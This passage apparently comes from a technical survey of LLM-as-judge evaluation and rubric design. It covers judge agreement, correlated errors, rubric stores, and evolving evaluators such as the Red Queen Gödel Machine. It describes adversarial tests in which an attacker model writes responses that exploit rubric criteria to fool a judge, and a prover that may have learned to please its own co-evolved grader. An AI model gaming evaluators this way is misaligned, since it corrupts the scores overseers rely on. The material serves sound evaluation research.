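Judges in Autorubric can also answer "cannot assess". By default, the software leaves those criteria out of the score, though a developer can have it count them as failures or give partial credit. A published agreement figure should come with the number of cases the judge declined, because a judge that skips the hard ones will look more accurate.

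### Why agreement is not validity

An evaluator is valid to the extent that it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *PReMISE* shows how a vague rubric asking for a "helpful, factual and clear" answer can lead a judge to reward a made-up one. In its example, a chatbot confidently promises 60 days for returning electronics when the shop's policy allows 30. A second judge with the same rubric and no copy of the policy could easily make the same mistake.

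Repeatability can be especially misleading, because a judge can give the same score every time and still disagree with human graders. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, although the nine human graders agreed almost perfectly with one another. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how stronger judges would grade better answers.

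**Judges that are wrong in the same places**

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges of different designs make different mistakes. They compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. All four judges applied the same criteria to 5,003 items from seven public benchmarks with human labels.

On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Average weighted kappa was 0.38 to 0.70 among the judges and 0.18 to 0.53 between the judges and the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each dataset, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have matched, based on how often each language model gave the same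 wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. On four of the six datasets with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels slightly better than individual raters agreed with the other raters. The judges also read rewritten criteria instead of the raters' original instructions, so every judge may have missed conventions that the raters knew. Still, whichever side was right, the judges' agreement with one another was a poor guide to their agreement with people.

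Judges may also agree because their verdicts depend more on a criterion's wording than on the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the question or the response. The classifiers did better than chance on both medical and research rubrics, even after the researchers corrected for unequal numbers of "met" and "not met" verdicts.

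That result alone doesn't prove a fault. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For the blood-test question, most replies would "mention the potassium reading", but far fewer would "state how soon to repeat the test".

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. A model wrote two responses to the same medical question, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. A working judge should accept the first and reject the second, but the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. They also tried keeping the response the same and reversing the meaning of the criterion. The verdict then changed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

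The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed material, and although the researchers checked it by hand, some pairs may not have been true opposites. Bagaria and colleagues deny that limited model capacity causes the problem, but they tested no stronger judge. The reversal test is still useful for any judge, because it requires only pairs that someone has confirmed to be opposites.

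### Auditing a rubric on four axes

*PReMISE* combines several of these checks. It audits reusable rubrics, meaning lists of criteria that apply to many prompts, on four axes:

- **Structure:** whether each criterion tests one thing, is consistent, has a clear scope, and can be checked from the available material.
- **Reliability:** whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether scores survive a rewording of the criteria.
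- **Preference fit:** whether the rubric captures what people prefer, and helps a judge pick the response they chose.
- **Resistance to attack:** how often a response can earn a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion.

For the last axis, one model reads a criterion and writes a response designed to exploit it. A judge scores the response from 0 to 10. A second model, which sees neither the judge's score nor the attacker's strategy, decides whether the response violates the criterion's purpose. The attack succeeds if the judge gives at least 7 and the second model confirms the violation. The audit included 500 attempts per criterion.

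The table shows some of the results for six sources of rubrics, averaged over four sets of human preferences, and for one repaired version. Structure is how many of five desirable properties a criterion has, on average.

| Rubric source | Structure | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Choice changes on a rerun | Judge fooled | Picks the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
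| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.531 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired | 4.39 | 0.519 | 27.4% | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No source of rubrics did best on all four measures. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubrics agreed with one another more than judges using almost any other source's, but attackers fooled them most often. Judges using Auto-Rubric's rubrics agreed least, but those rubrics were the hardest to exploit. This may be partly because they measured very little, since their criteria applied to only about 3% of the prompts in one dataset. The sources differed by less than 4 points in how often they led judges to the preferred response, but by 22 points in how often attackers succeeded.

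To repair a criterion, a model starts from responses that got undeserved credit and edits the wording, for example by stating when the criterion applies, naming something the judge must not reward, or capping the score if a key requirement is missing. The procedure keeps an edit only if, on a separate set of cases, fewer attacks succeed and agreement between judges doesn't fall. In the final test, the attack success rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement (alpha) slipped from 0.531 to 0.519. A developer who measured only agreement would have seen almost no difference between the original and repaired rubrics. Without the agreement requirement, the attack success rate fell to 29.9%, but alpha dropped to 0.488.

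These rates depend on the model that confirms the violations. A majority of three human checkers agreed with 72.7% of the violations it reported. If that share held before and after the repair, the rate of violations that people would confirm fell from about 34% to 26%. The true rates could be higher, because the model may have missed some violations and a stronger attacker might find others. *PReMISE* also doesn't test the repaired rubrics in training, where a policy would have many more chances to find a weakness.

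### One strong judge or a mixed panel

The usual argument for a panel depends on its members making independent errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the panel costs three times as much to run as one judge.

Actual panels have been closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they carried as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and the panel did little better than its best member, or did worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula for the effective number of overlapping criteria, those ten are worth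 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. With the same average correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.206, or about 4.9. Choosing judges from different families, or with different prompt styles, did not eliminate the shared errors.

A weak judge can also make a panel less accurate. On the invented conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's best judge, Gemini-3-Flash, matched 60.4% of labels exactly, compared with 51.0% for GPT-5.4-nano and 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. A majority vote of the three matched 57.1%, which is worse than Gemini alone. Running the same model three or five times raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's.

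If a developer has enough expert labels to identify the best judge, they should usually use that judge and add others only if the panel does better on held-out labels. Without labels, a mixed panel reduces the risk of relying on a very poor judge. A mixed panel also helps when the responses come from several companies' models, because judges from different model families don't all favour the same company's models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that a committee of judges from five families reduced this bias. A single judge unrelated to any of the graded models costs less.

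Using a panel of judges cannot fix a bad criterion. In the RubricBench example about savings with no interest rate given, adding judges who applied the generated rubric correctly would only have led to the better response being rejected more consistently. The reference panels that researchers use to check a judge during training have the same limit.

Developers often ask human experts to review only the cases on which judges disagree. This saves time but misses cases where all the judges make the same mistake. Experts should therefore also label a random sample of the cases on which the judges were unanimous. If they overturn 10 out of 100 verdicts, about 10% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and adding more judges of the same kind would probably leave most of those errors uncorrected.

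## Storing, reusing and revising rubrics

A good criterion takes work to write and test, and the next prompt may need a similar one. Some systems therefore keep a rubric store, a collection of criteria or grading lessons that they reuse and revise across tasks or training rounds.

Systems differ in what they store. After grading the walking tour, a system could keep the whole rubric with the user's request, or only the criterion "states the distance between stops". It could also keep a more abstract requirement, such as "fits the physical limits of the people involved", which also applies to a gym programme, or a lesson about grading, such as "length does not make an itinerary better".

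The system adds entries to the store, retrieves those that suit a prompt and merges those with the same meaning. It also changes their weights, retires those that no longer help, and records which version of the rubric produced each score. Adding and retrieving entries is fairly easy. The designs below differ mostly in how they determine when to revise or retire an entry.

### Criteria that follow the policy

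A rubric written before training can miss strengths and faults that appear only as the policy improves. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates its rubrics while training a model for deep research. GPT-4.1 is given the policy's current responses and the existing criteria, and it proposes new criteria. These go into a pool, and a filter removes the uninformative ones.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, borrowed this way of writing criteria for a comparison on medical questions, without DR Tulu's training in search and citation. They also built a system of their own, in which the policy writes the new criteria itself. (*EvoRubrics*, published a month later, is a different method, which trains rubric writer and policy as adversaries.) EvoRubric keeps a separate pool for each question and updates it whenever the question comes up in training:

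1. The policy writes eight responses. The same model then reads them, along with a fixed base rubric and the stored criteria, and writes four sets of new criteria.
2. A frozen copy of the model from before training rejects criteria that are wrong, impossible to check, trivial or already in the base rubric.
3. GPT-OSS-120B grades the eight responses on the criteria that remain.
4. The system compares each set's scores with the average scores from the other sets. A set is eligible for the pool only if its scores differ between responses and their correlation with that average exceeds 0.2.
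5. Stored criteria leave the pool if all eight responses now handle them correctly. The eligible set with the highest correlation enters, except for criteria that match a stored one word for word. If the pool then holds more than ten, the oldest leave.

The fourth step is the peer-consensus test. Suppose three sets for the blood-test question reward a clear explanation of the potassium reading and a fourth rewards headings. The fourth set will probably rank the replies differently and be excluded. But if three sets reward headings and only one rewards the explanation, the useful set is excluded. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not establish correctness.

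The policy's reward combines its score on the fixed base rubric with its score on the stored and new criteria. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs. LLMEval-Med is a Chinese medical test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged both.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Fixed, written by Qwen3-8B | 38.89 | 52.95 |
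| Revised by a separate, untrained Qwen3-8B | 39.53 | 51.73 |
| Revised by GPT-4.1, as in DR Tulu | 42.25 | 52.92 |
| EvoRubric without its pool | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| EvoRubric | 45.13 | 53.75 |

Revising the rubric was not enough by itself. Using an untrained small model as the reviser raised scores by 0.64 points on HealthBench but lowered them by 1.22 on LLMEval-Med. Using GPT-4.1 as the reviser worked better on HealthBench but only matched the fixed rubric on LLMEval-Med.

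The fifth row isolates the effect of the pool, because that version still writes new criteria at every step but doesn't carry any forward. Removing the pool lowered the score by 2.87 points on HealthBench and 1.34 on LLMEval-Med. The full system's scores had standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.84 between runs, so the first drop is fairly convincing and the second much less so. Removing the peer-consensus test lowered the scores more, by 4.33 and 3.59 points. Without the validity check in step 2, the LLMEval-Med score fell to 47.81, below the untrained model's.

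Human annotators favored EvoRubric less strongly than the judge did. In a blind comparison on 50 medical questions, they preferred EvoRubric's answer on 24 and the GPT-4.1 version's answer on 19, a difference that could easily be chance.

The pool also got worse during training. Three annotators audited it for 20 questions after each of four passes through the training data. The share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% to 5.1% with the validity check, and from 12.1% to 39.1% without it. The retirement rule may contribute to this because it removes sensible criteria once the policy learns to meet them, but can keep mistaken ones that good responses continue to fail.

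### Lessons from past grading

A store can also hold advice for the judge. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes Learning While Evaluating, in which a judge revises its own instructions as it works through a series of cases. The judge, GPT-4.1, picks the better of two answers to a question about an image.

The judge keeps its general grading principles in a text called a "meta-prompt". For each case, it uses the meta-prompt to write specific instructions, follows them to reach a verdict, and then comments on its own decision. After every four cases, it revises the meta-prompt using those comments. Updating in batches is meant to stop one odd case from shaping the principles.

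A selective version updates the meta-prompt less often. The judge first compares the two answers twice with an ordinary prompt, swapping their order the second time. If it picks the same answer both times, the system keeps that verdict. If the two verdicts differ, the system judges the case with the meta-prompt and then updates the meta-prompt.

The table shows how often each judge was right in both orders, and what it cost relative to an ordinary prompt.

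| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 52.9% | 74.7% | 1.0 |
| Instructions for each case, fixed meta-prompt | 52.9% | 74.2% | 2.5 |
| Meta-prompt updated on all cases | 64.6% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
| Meta-prompt updated on contradictions only | 64.8% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

The second and third rows differ only in the updating, so comparing them shows the effect of the store. The store added 11.7 points on one benchmark but lost 1.5 on the other, so accumulated lessons do not always help.

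The selective version looks best, but the measure favours it. It changes only verdicts where the judge contradicts itself when the answers are swapped, and those already count as wrong. It therefore cannot score below the ordinary prompt, however poor its lessons are. It also never revisits consistent errors. On VL-RewardBench, the ordinary judge picked the same answer in both orders 80.1% of the time and the right answer in both orders 52.9% of the time, so it was consistently wrong on 27.2% of cases. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect these errors without correct labels. They also report that a large open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, often failed to produce usable instructions once the updates began.

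### Requirements drawn from past cases

Human-written rubrics for earlier prompts are a more trustworthy source, but copying from a similar case can mislead. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a hotel room for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and mandatory fees. The most similar past request asked for a hotel under $300 per night. A rubric copied from it would apply the limit to each night and ignore the fees. A more useful criterion comes from a restaurant booking, where the total had to include a service charge for large groups.

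The RubricDuo system files past criteria by what they require as well as by topic. A language model reads each criterion with the prompt it came from and describes what the criterion checks. It then groups similar descriptions under shared concepts such as "budget compliance". The resulting graph links six broad dimensions (such as constraints, safety and format) to these concepts, and the concepts to individual criteria and their prompts.

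For a new prompt, a model picks the relevant concepts, and the system retrieves past prompts with similar wording or meaning. The rubric writer uses these concepts and prompts to draft a rubric. Then, for each draft criterion, the system looks up past criteria under the same concept, whatever their topic, and the rubric writer adapts the details that apply.

Deng and colleagues stored 917 prompts from RubricBench with their expert rubrics and tested the method on 230 others. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as judge, chose the response that people preferred.

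| Source of the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 47.1% |
| Similar past cases as examples (RubricRAG) | 50.7% |
| RubricDuo's two steps, without the graph | 53.0% |
| RubricDuo | 53.3% |
| Human experts | 75.1% |

Past rubrics helped, and so did the second step, which added 3.2 points to the draft's accuracy. Replacing the graph with a direct search of past cases and criteria by wording and meaning changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, less than one pair out of 230. Ordinary search is probably enough for a store of this size.

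The benefit also depends on which model writes the rubrics. The results above are for Qwen3.7-flash. RubricDuo raised accuracy from 45.5% to 55.0% with the older Qwen3.5-flash, but only from 54.9% to 55.9% with the newer Qwen3.8-flash, which is within the variation between runs. A stronger model may already have much of the knowledge in the store. Some of that knowledge carries over to other material. When the store held only RubricBench rubrics and the test came from HealthBench, the judge scored the better response higher in 47.9% of pairs, compared with 41.4% for rubrics written from the prompt alone.

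### A bank frozen during training and revised between rounds

RubricDuo builds its graph once, so its criteria do not respond to changes in the policy during training, while EvoRubric's can change every time a question comes up again. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. It trains an agent to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases by searching four legal databases, and uses rubrics to grade the agent's search queries. In one example, a man borrows a phone and runs off with it. The query "elements of the crime of fraud" is little help, because the choice between fraud and theft depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone.

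The bank has places for twelve rubrics, one for each combination of database and type of error. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy trains with the bank frozen. Its reward combines the rubric scores with the accuracy of its predictions.
2. The updated policy searches the training cases again, and the system pairs better and worse attempts at the same case. An attempt that got the charge and the sentence right beats one that got only the charge right.
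3. A language model compares the queries in each pair and proposes criteria that would explain the difference. It merges these with the old ones.
4. The system tests old and new criteria on held-out pairs and keeps those that consistently give higher scores to the queries from the better attempt.
5. Training stops when accuracy on separate validation cases no longer improves enough.

Freezing the bank holds every query in a round to the same standard. The fourth step can retire old criteria as well as reject new ones. The actual court judgments determine which attempt was better, but the better attempt may not contain the better query, since the agent may have reasoned better from the same evidence. The held-out pairs also come from searches made before the reinforcement learning began, so they can be used to check whether a criterion separates good early searches from bad ones, but they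 are a weaker test of criteria meant for the subtler mistakes of a later policy.

To isolate the effect of revision, Yang and colleagues compared the revised bank with the initial one, kept fixed, over three rounds, using the same starting model and number of training steps. Their training curves show accuracy continuing to improve with the revised bank in later rounds, while the gains from the fixed bank shrink. Averaged over all measures, the full method scored 61.5, and training on prediction accuracy without any rubrics scored 59.9. Revision therefore added at most 1.6 points to the average, unless training with the fixed bank scored lower than training without rubrics.

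The table compares the five designs with RuHarness, a system for improving agents.

| System | What it stores | What triggers a change | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Criteria in a pool | New responses from the policy | A separate model, GPT-4.1, writes the criteria |
| EvoRubric | Up to ten criteria per question, plus a fixed base rubric | The question returns in training | None; a frozen copy of the policy checks validity |
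| Learning While Evaluating | General grading principles | Four more cases, or a contradictory verdict | None |
| RubricDuo | Past rubrics, linked by shared requirements | Nothing after the graph is built | Experts wrote the stored criteria |
| LegalEvolver | Up to twelve rubrics for search queries | The end of a training round | Court judgments |
| RuHarness | Criteria for an agent's behaviour | A new round of agent runs | Results on the tasks |

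### What stale criteria do to an improving agent

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on outdated criteria. The paper studies RuHarness, which improves an agent without retraining its model by editing the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules around the model). The criteria describe behaviour that leads to failure, such as writing a script and never running it, and they guide the next edit.

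In each round, a judge marks every run of the agent as satisfying a criterion, violating it or not being a case where it applies. The judge doesn't know whether the run succeeded. The system then calculates each criterion's usefulness:

$$U=D+P+0.5\,C+0.5\,N-0.5\,R$$

$D$ is the violation rate in failed runs minus the rate in successful ones, counting only runs where the criterion applies. $P$ is how much more likely failure is in runs that violate the criterion than in all runs where it applies. $C$ is the share of failed runs that violate the criterion, $N$ is the share that no other criterion caught, and $R$ is the overlap with the most similar criterion.

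Suppose 20 runs fail and 20 succeed, and the criterion "runs every script it writes" applies to 15 of each. Ten of the failed runs and three of the successful ones violate it. Then $D$ is 10/15 − 3/15 = 0.47, $P$ is 10/13 − 15/30 = 0.27 and $C$ is 10/20 = 0.5. With $N$ at 0.1 and $R$ at 0.4, the usefulness $U$ is 0.84. Once an edit makes the agent run its scripts, violations become rare and the criterion loses most of its usefulness. The system ranks criteria by a cautious estimate of $U$, to avoid trusting a criterion based on only a few runs, and uses only the top ten.

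The system makes a criterion dormant when agents violate it in fewer than 5% of runs for three rounds. It reactivates the criterion if the violation rate reaches 15%, and retires it after four dormant rounds. Because an old fault can come back, this is safer than EvoRubric's rule, which deletes a stored criterion as soon as all eight responses handle it correctly.

The next table shows the percentage of new tasks solved by an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

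| Criteria guiding the edits | Information retrieval | Knowledge work | Software engineering | Writing code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated, top ten | 30.8 | 52.0 | 63.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Updated, whole pool | 30.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| None | 23.1 | 44.0 | 52.8 | 65.1 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Initial criteria, never updated | 29.2 | 34.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 44.4 |
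| (Agent before any edits) | 20.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 65.1 | 46.0 | 44.2 |

Updated criteria beat frozen ones in all five fields, by 9.3 points on average. With frozen criteria, the agent ended up hardly better than before any edits. On knowledge work, Chen and colleagues tracked the share of failed runs in which the agent violated at least one of the criteria in use. That share fell over time with frozen criteria but stayed high in most rounds with updated ones, so the frozen criteria no longer covered the agent's current faults.

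The claim that stale criteria are worse than none is less well supported. Frozen criteria did better than no criteria in three fields and worse in two, by five tasks out of 50 and seven out of 86. The ablation covers only one model and does not report variation between runs. RuHarness uses its criteria only to suggest edits, and accepts an edit only if the agent then solves more tasks in a separate validation set. In reinforcement learning, where the criteria are part of the reward, a stale rubric could do different damage.

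### How a store fails, and how to notice

EvoRubric's check for identical wording would let in both "explains that the potassium reading is high" and "tells the user that potassium is above normal", so the same quality would count twice. In the final audit, 149 of the 157 stored criteria were valid, but only 118 covered distinct points beyond the base rubric. About a fifth of the pool was therefore valid but redundant.

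Comparing verdicts is a better way to find overlapping criteria than comparing wording. For two criteria, RuHarness divides the number of runs that violate both by the number that violate at least one. If 12 runs violate one criterion, 10 violate the other, and 8 violate both, the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. Criteria with a high overlap are worth rereading and perhaps merging, although two different faults can also occur together.

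*The store keeps growing.* This raises grading costs, and useful criteria get lost among useless ones. In RuHarness, 29.9% of the whole pool had no positive diagnostic value, compared with 0.5% of the top ten, and using the whole pool lowered performance on new tasks by 4.7 points. A size limit helps, such as GrowLoop's cap on rubric length, but the system still has to choose what to delete. EvoRubric deletes the oldest entry, which may be the most important one. Ranking entries by current usefulness is better, as long as safety criteria stay even when no response violates them.

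*Criteria overfit the cases they came from.* Improvements on those cases then don't carry over to new ones. Meta-Harness, a rival method that Chen and colleagues tested, raised the same agent's score by 6.1 points on the tasks used for editing but only 2.3 on new tasks. RuHarness raised it by 7.8 points on the editing tasks and 9.5 on new ones. RuHarness writes criteria only for faults that recur across several tasks, while LegalEvolver uses held-out pairs to check its criteria. Without a test of this kind, a store can easily fill up with rules like the $300 nightly limit.

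*Scores from different rubric versions can't be compared directly.* In the walking-tour rubric, the tour with steps but no invented opening hours scored 11/14, or 0.79. Suppose the policy stops inventing opening hours and the system retires that criterion. The same tour now scores 7/10, or 0.70, so its quality appears to have dropped. The usual sign of this problem is a sudden jump or fall in the average score when the rubric is revised.

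This matters less for the training step, since EvoRubric compares each response only with others written for the same question at the same time and graded on the same criteria. It matters a great deal for judging progress, so Guan and colleagues plot their training curves on the fixed base rubric. Learning While Evaluating has the problem within a single test, because the judge grades the first case and the thousandth under different principles. Jwa and colleagues averaged their results over three random orders, which makes the overall accuracy more reliable, but the judge still grades individual cases under different principles.

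A developer who revises stored rubrics should save a version number with every score and regrade a fixed set of old responses under each new version to measure how much the scores change. Some systems discard all earlier scores when they replace an evaluator.

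## Letting a system propose new evaluators and choosing among them

Some systems write new evaluators instead of revising stored criteria. Each evaluator can be a prompt, a program or a grading agent, and the system needs a rule for choosing which one to use.

Suppose a developer has an evaluator for replies to the blood-test question, and 100 replies that physicians have marked acceptable or unacceptable. Those 100 replies are the anchor set. The selection loop has five steps:

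1. A model proposes new evaluators, usually by editing the current one.
2. The system runs each candidate on the anchor set and counts how often its verdict matches the physicians'.
3. A fixed rule compares the candidates with the current evaluator, then promotes the best one or keeps the incumbent.
4. After a promotion, the system discards the scores that depended on the old evaluator.
5. The new evaluator grades the policy's outputs until the next comparison.

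The anchor set ties the choice of evaluators to human judgment. If the system chose evaluators based on how highly they scored the policy, it would select the most lenient one.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete version of this loop. The title refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change helps, and to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

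The system searches a growing tree of workspaces. Each workspace holds the prompts and code of agents that do a task, such as writing a scientific paper, and of evaluators, such as a paper reviewer. It also holds a "meta-agent", which edits the workspace to produce a child. The underlying language models do not change. At each step, the system either creates a child or tests an existing workspace on one task and records a pass or a fail. It chooses parents by the pooled success rate of a workspace and all its descendants, because a workspace's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants perform.

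The search runs in epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent, so all the grades follow the same standard. Meanwhile, new evaluators are developed in the workspaces, and the system tests them on an anchor set with human or objective labels. A new evaluator can replace the current one only at a checkpoint between epochs. Checkpoints come at powers of two (after 64 evaluations, then 128, then 256), so they become less frequent as the search goes on.

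Iacob and colleagues split the labelled data into three parts. The meta-agent can see results on the training part while it edits. Results on the validation part, which is the anchor set, determine which evaluator grades, and the meta-agent never sees them. The test part stays unused until the search is over.

### A cautious estimate of accuracy

The system ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, because raw accuracy would favour candidates that got lucky on a few items. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, then after an evaluator has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times, its accuracy follows the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$. The evaluator's score is the 5th percentile of this distribution, so its accuracy is above the score with 95% probability. The system chooses the evaluator with the highest score and keeps the incumbent in a tie.

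| Evaluator | Correct | Raw accuracy | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.73 |
| Challenger | 17 of 20 | 85% | 0.67 |
| Same challenger, tested further | 85 of 100 | 85% | 0.78 |

After 20 items, the challenger has the higher accuracy, but the incumbent stays. If the challenger keeps the same accuracy over 100 items, it replaces the incumbent. The system ignores candidates with fewer than five results. A candidate with five results, all correct, would score only 0.61.

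The rule protects against relying on too little evidence, but not against chance differences between two well-tested evaluators. A challenger with 81 correct out of 100 replaces an incumbent with 80, although a one-item difference is very weak evidence that the challenger is better.

### Erasing scores that depended on the old evaluator

Suppose the old reviewer accepted 24 of 30 papers by writer A. A stricter reviewer takes over and accepts 3 of A's next 10 papers and 6 of 10 by a newer writer, B. Pooling all the verdicts ranks A first, with 27 of 40 papers accepted (68%) to B's 60%, even though the current reviewer accepts B's papers at twice the rate of A's.

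The Red Queen system avoids this by recording which evaluators affected each result and, when it replaces an evaluator, deleting only the results that depended on it. It keeps the papers and the results of running code against tests. The new reviewer regrades stored papers only when the search returns to the workspace that produced them, which saves work on abandoned branches. Even regrading every record at every checkpoint would take at most twice as many gradings as the whole search budget, because the checkpoints are widely spaced.

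When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new evaluator replaced the old one (the rank correlation with the old order was at least 0.90). Erasure therefore lets a new evaluator change the search, but the evidence that it leads to better evaluators is weak. In an experiment with a smaller model, the final reviewer matched 95.0% of anchor labels with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of error of about 10 points.

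### Testing reviewers on what their predecessor accepted

Testing a reviewer on human-labelled papers does not show how it treats papers written by AI. The fixed-evaluator search produced a reviewer that accepted 45% of the human-written papers in a test set but 64% to 86% of papers by AI writers.

To counter this leniency, the system collects the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. Let $p_+$ be the share of good human papers that a reviewer accepts, $p_-$ the share of poor human papers that it rejects, and $r$ the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. Its score is

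$$Q=\frac{p_+}{2}+\frac{p_-}{4}+\frac{r}{4}.$$

In practice, each share is a cautious estimate of the kind described above. For example, a reviewer that accepts 90% of the good human papers, rejects 80% of the poor ones and rejects 20% of the AI papers would score 0.70. A second reviewer, with 80%, 85% and 75%, would score 0.80 and be chosen, although it is less accurate on human papers (82.5% compared with 85%).

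Something similar happened in the experiment. The replaced reviewer had been prompted to judge a paper as a whole and forgive flaws in presentation. The new reviewer was prompted to accept a paper only if it had a clear contribution, sound methods, a proper comparison with earlier work and evidence for its claims. Both prompts had appeared early in the search, and the choice between them depended on the collected papers.

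The new reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of AI ones, so the gap had closed. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 84% for the best reviewer from the same search and 88% for the lenient reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Half of the human papers in the test were labeled as deserving acceptance, so the new reviewer was too harsh on them.

Nobody had checked that the collected AI papers were bad. If some of them deserved acceptance, the score rewards a reviewer for recognising AI writing and rejecting it. Similarly, equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones.

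### Results in coding, papers and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Most experiments used GPT-5.5, but those on DeepSWE, a set of difficult programming tasks, used GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the best agent from each search.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Solved, of 28 held-out tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
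| Polyglot (shorter coding tasks) | Solved, of 166 held-out tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Scientific papers | Accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs | Average score out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding gains amount to two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, and better code review may explain little of them. On DeepSWE, the system replaced its reviewer 11 times, but every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The search created its best coder after only the third replacement. Shared code is a more likely source of the gains, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and the reviewer both use.

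The last reviewer was better at telling passing patches from failing ones but far too strict. It accepted 20.8% of failing patches and only 35.0% of passing ones. Its anchor set was made up of patches by other models, half of them near misses that passed 91% of the tests on average. A coder's ordinary output has a different mix of faults, which may be one reason a higher anchor score carried over so poorly to the search.

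The result on papers is larger and does not depend on the system's own reviewer. Without that reviewer, average acceptance is 25.7% for the fixed-evaluator writer and 43.7% for the Red Queen writer. Finding the best Red Queen writer took about five times as many tokens as finding the baseline, but another Red Queen writer, found with nearly the same number of tokens as the baseline, reached 38.8% with all four reviewers. The comparison may still overstate the new method's advantage, because the frozen reviewer in the control accepted just 1% of the baseline writer's papers, and an evaluator that rejects nearly everything gives a search little guidance. No human expert read the papers, so the acceptance rates reflect only the judgments of AI reviewers.

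In the proof experiment, the system also developed its own grader. The first edit turned a one-line instruction into a rubric for identifying the key steps, checking whether the proof established each one, and awarding 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. A later edit added an instruction to give credit for valid proofs that were brief or differed from the reference solution. This grader agreed with human grades better than the fixed graders did, and finding it cost a third as much as finding the best HGM-H grader.

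The gain for the prover, the agent that writes the proofs, is less convincing. The Red Queen prover scored 4.33 and a fixed, human-designed prover scored 4.07, a difference of 0.26 points with standard errors of about 0.4. One of the three graders on the panel had developed alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader's scores, the Red Queen prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the Red Queen prover's 20 proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 8 and 9. This would be expected if the prover had partly learned to write proofs that its own grader scores highly, but 20 problems are too few to establish it.

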